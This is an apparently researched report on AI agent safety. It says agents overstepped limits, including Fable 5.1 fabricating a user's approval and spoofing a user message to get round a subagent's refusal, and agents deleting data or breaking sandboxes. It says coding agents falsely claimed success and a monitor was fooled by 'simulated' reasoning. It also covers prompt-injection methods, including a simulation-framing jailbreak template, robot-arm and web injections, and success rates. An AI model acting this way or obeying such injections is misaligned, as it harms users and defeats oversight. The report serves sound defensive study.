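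In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model invented a quotation from the user to show that it had been given. In another, a user had told the agent to "post" a code review. A subagent, a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the job, refused to post it without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another subagent with a message presented as coming from the user. Anthropic's "auto mode", a safeguard that checks proposed actions before they run, blocked this attempt. Both cases look more like the model knowingly overstepping its authority than misreading its instructions, because it had recognised that it needed permission and then made it up.

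The rate is low, but it is measured per completion, which is a single response from the model, and a long task may contain many. If a task takes twenty completions, a rate of one in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) could mean a workaround in as many as one task in 500. The true figure could be lower, because that rate is an upper limit and one task may contain several workarounds, or higher, because an automated monitor can miss some. Even a much lower rate would produce cases every day among millions of users.

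Rates of overreach are much higher in tests where a model can't complete its task within the limits it was given. After the break-ins, Anthropic ran eight models through two kinds of simulated task. The first was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, in which the researchers counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The second was ordinary software work that the model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

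| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much less common, except with Mythos 5. The hacking exercise shows no such trend, since Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6. The software running these tests is designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in real work.

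The latest figures show further improvement on sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a separate test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of that fall may reflect models recognising that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. A model may behave better because it suspects that somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing is real. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely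 harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

### Clearer permissions and wider access

One reply is that poor security caused most of this. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic as failures of containment, which ordinary security practice can prevent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

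Its experiments also show that clear permissions can change what a model does. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model engaged with the real company's site about 69 per cent of the time. This fell to 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading, when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator told the model directly that access was prohibited. The research model gave up within four turns of losing its target whenever its instructions allowed it to stop without a penalty. An employer would be foolish not to tell an agent that reporting a blocked task is an acceptable result, since this is easy to do.

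However, instructions can become less effective during a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An office manager therefore can't assume that an agent will still follow a limit set hours before. Software outside the model has to enforce the most important limits, as people who want agents limited by design have argued.

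Serious cases also seem to be rare. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and found nothing else as severe. But most of those runs gave the model no way to reach an outsider's system. Office agents have one whenever they can send mail, browse the web or make payments.

The main answer to the claim that overreach is rare and falling is that people give better agents more to do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier: it can do more damage when it acts badly, it chooses methods that people find harder to follow, and people check it less because it works well without them. People would never let an assistant pay invoices if it misread one request in twenty, but they might let one that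 misreads one in 100,000 pay invoices and access stored passwords.

Improvement isn't guaranteed either. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more prone to overreach than the model before it. During 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, tentatively agreed with "low" for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That rating covers only catastrophes, so smaller incidents could still occur in offices at a steady rate.

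People who hold this view want developers to remove faulty training tasks, reward models when they stop, and monitor what agents do. Anthropic also wants an agreed, verifiable limit on the pace of development, to give this research time to catch up. But the reasoning that leads a model to take an action may also mislead the system monitoring it. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

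## Are agents becoming harder to hijack?

Some agents became much harder to hijack with the same attacks during 2026. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in July, the attack success rate fell by about 90 per cent in three of the company's tests. But in September, Anthropic published results from a stronger automated attacker, which succeeded in more than 90 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks. These findings are compatible because an attack success rate depends on the attacker, the model and the tasks, and changing any one of them can change the rate greatly.

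### What an attack success rate depends on

Suppose a thief wants to hijack the agent that checks an office manager's invoices. The thief's chances depend partly on the surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. The agent might receive the invoice as text from a mail tool, open it in a browser, or control a whole computer using screenshots and the mouse. The chances also depend on how many times the thief can try, whether the thief learns from each failure, and which safeguards are on.

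Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the rate of successful attacks can vary for a single model. Two of the tests used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human help. In coding tasks, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each scenario and no extra safeguards. When the model controlled a whole computer, 17.8 per cent of Shade's first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt it had succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of scenarios. In a browser, a different attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios and succeeded at least once in about 2 per cent of them.

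Extra safeguards cut the success rate of first attacks on agents using a whole computer to 9.7 per cent, but Shade still succeeded in 57.1 per cent of scenarios within 200 attempts. A company could truthfully advertise only the first figure, which would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

Attacks must succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, a thief would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and almost a 100 per cent chance within 200. In fact, every attempt failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios.

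Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, Shade succeeded in 11 scenarios without the safeguards and eight with them. The remaining scenarios may still be vulnerable, since an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row. An employer therefore learns little from the average rate unless it knows which scenarios its own tasks resemble.

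The choice of attacker mattered just as much. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade because the older one could no longer beat Opus 4.5 when that model reasoned before acting. The older version also failed completely against Opus 4.6 in the same mode, while the stronger version produced the 78.6 per cent figure against the same model.

### The public competition

Gray Swan has also tested agents with human attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded.

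In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox contained instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user who saw only the summary would have missed the deadline without knowing why.

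The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted, because of the rule about concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its answer did not meet the other conditions for success. Despite the low rate per attempt against Opus 4.5, participants eventually beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes against every model built up at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

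The competition provided little evidence that more capable models are automatically harder to hijack. Models that scored higher on a set of very difficult science questions tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on those questions, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's general ability.

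The researchers also tested whether attacks that work on one model work on others. They reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could reuse a trick from one model on the next, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Even so, the result suggests that using several developers' models gives a company limited protection against shared failures, because an attack that beats the most resistant model will often work on the others.

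One participant wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel, so the agent treated the planted text as orders from whoever ran the system. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test in 2026 after deciding that its surroundings were probably simulated, though no such attacker was involved. Attackers may be able to exploit this kind of belief in newer models as well.

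Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on the models' vulnerability to a single planted message. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But the limit holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The rates also don't measure how often attacks happen or succeed outside a competition.

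### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The best evidence of progress comes from running the same attacks on an old model and its replacement. Anthropic did this in July 2026 for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The table shows results for both models when they reason before acting. Shade has 200 attempts at each coding and computer scenario, while the browser attacks have ten attempts.

| Test | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios broken | Opus 5, scenarios broken |
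|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Whole computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Browser with auto mode | 0.08% | 0% | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The first three rows exclude Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, so the improvement there comes from the model. Auto mode checks the agent's proposed actions and uses probes to scan tool results for planted instructions. In the browser, adding the safeguards to Opus 4.8 helped more than replacing it with Opus 5.

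The improvement was smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark, a fixed set of 1,130 attacks written by people for its competitions that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. The most resistant model from any other developer, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 per cent. Progress wasn't uniform across the industry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0 per cent, barely better than the 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

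The zero in the last row of the table comes from 129 scenarios, which are too few to establish a very low rate. If one scenario in 100 were vulnerable, a test of that size would still have a 27 per cent chance of finding none. The result nevertheless led to hopeful coverage, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

No attacks succeeded in September either, when Anthropic tested Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on. However, the attacks came from earlier testing against Opus 4.7, and nobody had tailored them to the newer models or to auto mode. The result therefore shows that old attacks had stopped working. An attacker who could experiment with auto mode might do better.

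When the agents were using a whole computer, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference too small to be meaningful. Fable 5.1 did clearly better on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for Opus 5.

That 4.8 per cent is more than double the July figure for the same model. Since July, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun running the benchmark with its ordinary misuse filters on, but found they made little difference to the newer models' results. Most of the rise therefore probably came from the new attacks.

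### A safeguard that weakened another

Fable 5.1 was easier to hijack in coding tasks than the model before it. Shade succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68 per cent against Opus 5 in the same test. Anthropic traced almost all of the gap to a safeguard meant for a different danger.

To keep its strongest public models from helping criminals break into computers, Anthropic uses a classifier that detects exchanges resembling hacking and can pass them to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Planted instructions in a coding task can also resemble hacking. In this test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so a programmer who had picked the newest model would usually have been using an older, more easily hijacked one during an attack.

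Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them succeeded. That is encouraging, but the 369 requests weren't a random sample. The classifier had probably removed the requests with the most dangerous instructions, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

For users, the hijacking rate of the whole system matters more than that of the model inside it. A developer could improve both the model and the misuse filter and still end up with an agent that is easier to hijack.

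### Attackers who adapt

A developer can adjust a defence until every attack in a known collection fails, then report an attack success rate of zero. An adaptive attacker studies what the finished defence blocks, changes the attack and tries again.

Nasr and colleagues examined adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Dziemian and colleagues note that the study's adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Anthropic cites the same study in warning that fixed collections of test attacks can give "a false sense of security".

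Shade partly addresses this problem. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. For the September tests, Gray Swan made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each.

| Model, reasoning before it acts | Earlier Shade, successful attempts | Stronger Shade, successful attempts | Stronger Shade with probes on, successful attempts | Scenarios broken with probes on |
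|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as the success rates. Opus 5 had looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier Shade, but now it was the weakest of the four. The probes cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths. It still broke all 40 scenarios at least once, so in this test the probes mainly forced it to make more attempts.

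As before, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5, however, succeeded against those models directly.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack, even when they come from the same company. Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper and generally less capable line of Claude models, but it resisted the stronger Shade best when the probes were off. Part of its advantage is that the classifier never passed its requests to Opus 4.8, at least in the test with the earlier Shade. But Anthropic's July browser tests didn't include that handover, and attacks without safeguards in place still succeeded in only 0.93 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 29.7 per cent against the far more capable Mythos 5.

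Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test because it trained on the same scenarios used to measure it. A real thief wouldn't know exactly how a company had set up its agent, and 200 suspicious emails might alert somebody. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93 per cent as the risk an ordinary programmer faces. They are weaker for a widely used agent with standard settings, because a thief can practise attacking it in private.

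The coding tests also had only the probes on, whereas Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, which can block an agent's actions too. Willison reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5, which Rehberger said worked 80 per cent of the time. One attack doesn't establish a general success rate, but it is a reason to take little comfort from the August test of Claude Code, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. Those attempts may not have included anything like Rehberger's.

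Anthropic reported on 22 September that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it published, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the detailed figures for Fable 5.1 described the previous model after only ten weeks.

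### Coding agents with a robot arm

Resistance that a model learns in one setting may not carry over to another. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) connected OpenAI's Codex to a simulated robot arm. They planted instructions in emails, in updates that appeared to come from the arm's manufacturer, and in the output of the arm's control software. The attacks succeeded in 82 to 91 per cent of trials, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

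In one case, an email falsely claimed that one of the arm's joints could turn no more than 40 degrees. The agent changed the limit in the arm's settings from 320 degrees to 40, which would have restricted the arm in every later task. In another, an email told the agent to press Enter while a nearby computer displayed a window for installing malicious software. By pressing the physical key, the arm could confirm the installation without triggering the approval prompt that Codex normally shows before taking such a step in software.

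The models included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as much more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high didn't help. The attacks worked 91 per cent of the time at both settings, and 82 per cent at medium. None of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation during the study, even when users made openly harmful requests.

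The percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with a set of just 11 injection cases, where nine successes would give 82 per cent and ten would give 91 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be little more than half. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, but none involved injection.

The gap with Fable 5.1's 1.0 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark is still very large. This could be partly because the models come from different developers. It could also be because the planted text was often believable technical information, such as a joint limit, that an honest engineer might have sent. An agent trained to notice suspicious commands could easily accept a false fact, just as an agent handling invoices could accept a false total.

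Unfamiliarity with robot settings may also have contributed to the failure. A developer can train an agent on thousands of malicious emails and web pages, but probably has far fewer examples of malicious robot settings. Sun and Zhang didn't try equivalent attacks in ordinary office tasks, so we can't tell from their study how much of the failure was due to the robot. The result is still a reason for employers to be cautious whenever they connect an agent to a new kind of tool, even if the agent has done well in tests with email and browsers.

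### What result would settle the question

Fixed benchmarks are good for comparing two models under the same conditions and for checking that a new model hasn't become vulnerable again to an old attack, but they are bad at showing a trend over time. In February, attacks succeeded in 0.29 per cent of browser attempts against Opus 4.6. In July, they succeeded in 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The two tests used different scenarios and attacks, so the roughly hundredfold difference doesn't mean Claude became that much easier to hijack.

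Benchmarks become easier as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement uses attacks from a competition, and models that took part tend to do worse because people wrote many of the attacks to target them. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that didn't take part. Gray Swan also shares successful attacks with the developers of the affected models, who could use the attacks to train their next models. A better score might then reflect familiarity with these attacks more than resistance to new ones.

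Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some tests in earlier system cards as "without thinking", although they let the model reason first.

To show convincingly that agents have become hard to hijack, a test would need skilled attackers who could practise on the finished product with its default safeguards on, and who had enough money and time to keep adapting. Someone other than the developer should choose the tasks. The attackers' success rate would have to stay low as their budget grew. The testers would also have to report how much ordinary work the agent completed, because an agent could resist email attacks by ignoring all email, including messages it needed for its work.

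Anthropic used to publish something close to this, from a live bug bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly. When it released Opus 5 in July, it was still setting up the bounty for that model.

If every new attacker restored high success rates against finished products, that would be evidence that agents are not becoming harder to hijack. So far, the stronger versions of Shade have done this only against models with some or all of their safeguards off. They raised the share of computer scenarios broken on Opus 4.6 from zero to 78.6 per cent, and the share of successful coding attempts on Opus 5 from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent. Rehberger's attack, however, targeted auto mode, so independent tests of it and similar attacks would be especially informative.

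To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need to see about 30,000 independent attempts all fail. Anthropic's September browser test of Fable 5.1 had 1,100 attempts, ten at each scenario. Even 30,000 failures would justify that confidence only for attackers as capable as the ones in the test.

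## What harm has been seen so far, and from which causes?

Researchers have found thousands of web pages with instructions planted for AI systems, but almost no confirmed losses from them. The better-documented losses come from agents that damaged their own users' work with no attacker involved. Attacks could still be the greater danger, because people notice much sooner when files are deleted than when they are copied.

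### Planted instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages each month. A plain text search mostly turns up research papers, tutorials and security articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three stages. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI". It then used its language model Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

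Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, which is harmless. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, and one site lured them to a page that sends endless text.

Few injections were designed to steal data, and the example Google gave appeared to be a site owner's experiment. Several sites contained commands telling an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these crude commands were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

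Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious class grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't say how many pages this involved, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) supplies the missing counts for an earlier month. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These extra cases help show what people are planting but not how common it is, because the team searched those services specifically for suspicious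 phrases.

The table gives the purposes the team identified. Some injections had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
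| Promote a product, source, business or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections were meant to make the AI return nonsense, most often a list of random numbers. A more dangerous group of 157 injections included commands to delete files or database tables. Another 48 promoted a job candidate to software that screens applications, one of the few examples aimed directly at office work.

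Site operators had written about four-fifths of the injections in Common Crawl, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2 per cent. Much of what the team found is therefore part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages. These injections can still affect an office worker's agent. If one makes the agent return random numbers when comparing suppliers, the user loses the comparison, even if the site's owner only wanted to annoy a data collector.

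About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments or the headers a server sends before the page. Others used tiny or white text, which brought the hidden share to 87 per cent, so a person checking the same page would usually see nothing wrong. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection at that time.

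Eight pages in a million is a low rate, but if 35 million people each had an agent open 50 random pages a week, the agents would still come across about 14,000 affected pages. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, which reduces the risk. But an attacker can push a page up the search results so that agents find it more often.

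### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 language models. They asked each model to summarise the affected page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. The closed-source models, which include OpenAI's GPT models, followed the instruction in five of 800 trials.

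Across all the models, the rate was 3.9 per cent for plain text and 1.1 per cent for HTML, the code behind a web page. HTML can show that a sentence is invisible or inside a comment, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence. A developer who converts pages to plain text to save space may therefore make an agent easier to fool.

The lowest rate, 0.2 per cent, was for the server's full response, but this overstates how well the models resisted. In about a quarter of those trials, the model gave no usable answer, mainly because the page was too long for it. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it anyway.

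The trials tested summarisers rather than complete agents, so they don't show how often an agent would have sent an email or deleted a file. A complete agent can do more damage, but it may also have safeguards that the models in these trials lacked. The success rate was low partly because most page owners had put little effort into their planted instructions, which were much cruder than the attacks used in competitions and developers' own tests. Those attacks succeed far more often against some models.

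### Attacks aimed at money

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more elaborate attempt. A scam page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 injections meant to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. Some of the injected text was invisible, some was in code that the browser decoded only after the page had loaded, and some repeated the command in several languages.

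Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an advertisement checker in real use. Other pages it found were designed to make agents buy a subscription, delete a database or recommend a phishing site that posed as a well-known betting brand. The attempts are confirmed, but Unit 42 didn't identify anyone who lost money or data.

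The share of injections that look dangerous depends heavily on where researchers search. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 per cent of the injections in Unit 42's records, while attempts to make an AI run harmful commands made up only about 1 per cent of those in Khodayari's collection. Unit 42's data came from its company's security systems rather than a general archive of the web, and the two teams also used different categories.

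*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two more campaigns, which the security company Zscaler reported in July. The attackers first manipulated search results to make their pages easier to find. One page imitated the documentation for a piece of programming software. On it, the attackers told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text instructing agents to treat the page as the official site.

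Zscaler built its own agent and tested it on these pages with 26 language models. With four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, the agent paid for the bogus key. Two others, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they weren't given the real one for comparison. This suggests that an employer could reduce the risk by giving an agent the correct addresses of its bank and suppliers instead of letting it search for them.

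The cryptocurrency wallet from the first campaign had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the 0.0012 ether that the attackers asked agents to pay. Their page was also meant to cheat human programmers, who may have sent these payments. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspected that the attackers kept the price between $1 and $5 so that payments wouldn't trigger fraud alerts or exceed an agent's spending limit. If so, a limit on each payment won't be enough, and employers also need to limit an agent's total spending and restrict whom it can pay.

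The skills.sh campaign had a far larger audience, but researchers again could not say how many users had lost anything. In these cases, people are clearly trying to rob agents' users, but how often they succeed is unknown.

### What web scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, so it has little from social networks. It also doesn't contain email, calendars or shared files, where an office agent finds much of its material. A scan of Common Crawl would not have found the email in EchoLeak, for example. Even on public pages, a search for known English phrases can miss new wording, other languages and disguised text. A site's owner can also show the planted text only to AI agents and send crawlers a page without it.

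*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a December 2026 case in which a developer's agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for controlling cloud services with typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, the service began returning errors. Some contained a long passage in English telling the agent to send back the user's login name, email address and internet address, as well as the location of the project's code, the agent's current task and its instructions.

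The developer repeated the requests with separate software, and the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address, so they didn't seem to come from a tampered copy of the tool. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said it had been trying to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, would use the details only for security, and would stop sending such prompts.

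The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had complied, and the company didn't say whether it had received any data. The company may have been acting defensively, but it still wrote instructions to make an agent disclose information without asking the agent's user. A scan of web pages could not have found the instructions, because they appeared only in replies to a particular program. A rule to trust official sources wouldn't have stopped an agent from following them, because they came from an official source.

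### Damage without an attacker

The most detailed evidence of harm that agents cause by themselves comes from complaints about coding tools. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 public reports of bugs and other problems from the GitHub pages of 13 systems. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure, which left 789. People then read those and confirmed 547, removing feature requests, setup mistakes and bugs that had done no practical harm.

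Al Hasan and Biswas also screened 68,816 research papers and found 185 that described how AI-written code or coding agents can fail. This let them compare users' complaints with what researchers had studied. The table shows some of their 33 types of failure. One incident can belong to several.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
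| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Bypassed authorisation | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Lost track of earlier information or limits | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Exposed secrets, such as passwords | 44 | 8.0% | 13 |
| Violated copyright | 1 | 0.2% | 10 |

Only two of the papers dealt with any of the three most common failures, and both were about broken constraints. Researchers had paid more attention to copyright and to invented software packages, which were the main worries when AI tools only suggested code. The search covered papers up to December 2025 from 22 leading conferences and journals and excluded general AI safety research unrelated to programming, so it may have missed work on agents that ignore limits in other settings. Even so, researchers who specialised in AI-written code had hardly studied the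 problems that users of coding agents were reporting most.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity, the two highest levels on a five-point scale. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48. Over 65 per cent of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up software, two jobs that usually require permission to change things. When an agent couldn't finish such a job, it often made unauthorised changes or falsely claimed success instead of stopping.

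The reports seldom include a full record of what the agent did, so they rarely show whether it misread an instruction or knowingly ignored it. Al Hasan and Biswas use words such as "deception" to describe how an agent's output looked, not what the agent intended. They also examined the causes of 15 cases and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. That is too few cases to establish where the fault usually lies, but it suggests that better models alone won't prevent every failure.

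### Two failures from start to finish

In September 2025, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service hosted on Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and applications for others. The developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code," but it changed an existing configuration file, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences.

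The agent had also added a library for connecting to Amazon's storage service without checking whether it would run on Cloudflare. The library didn't, and the developer's whole service crashed. The developer got it working again with an emergency rollback to an earlier version, but reported losing several hours and some of the service's working features in the episode.

This incident had two causes. The agent overreached when it edited a file it had been told to leave alone, and it made a mistake when it chose the library. Read-only access to the existing files would have prevented the edit, and a trial run on a test copy would probably have exposed the bad library. The agent's false report made things worse because the developer could no longer rely on the agent to explain what had gone wrong. The service recovered because there was an earlier version to restore.

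In the second case, an agent made a costly error without breaking an instruction or crashing. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a small development database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The data was only 35 megabytes, but the agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month. It also duplicated services the developer already had. It hadn't checked the size of the data, the prices or the existing services, and it didn't warn the developer about the cost.

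The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. A suitable setup would have cost about $30. Switching off the unnecessary services would stop further charges, but restoring an earlier version of the system would not recover the money. An alert for any bill above $50 would have revealed the problem in the first month. Without one, the agent appeared to have done the job well, since the database would have passed even a careful user's tests.

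Other users lost work they had already done. One reported that an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work, damaging a project that had taken 23 days. Al Hasan and Biswas also mention a well-known case in which an agent from the coding company Replit ran commands without permission and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. A backup helps in such cases only if the agent can't delete it too.

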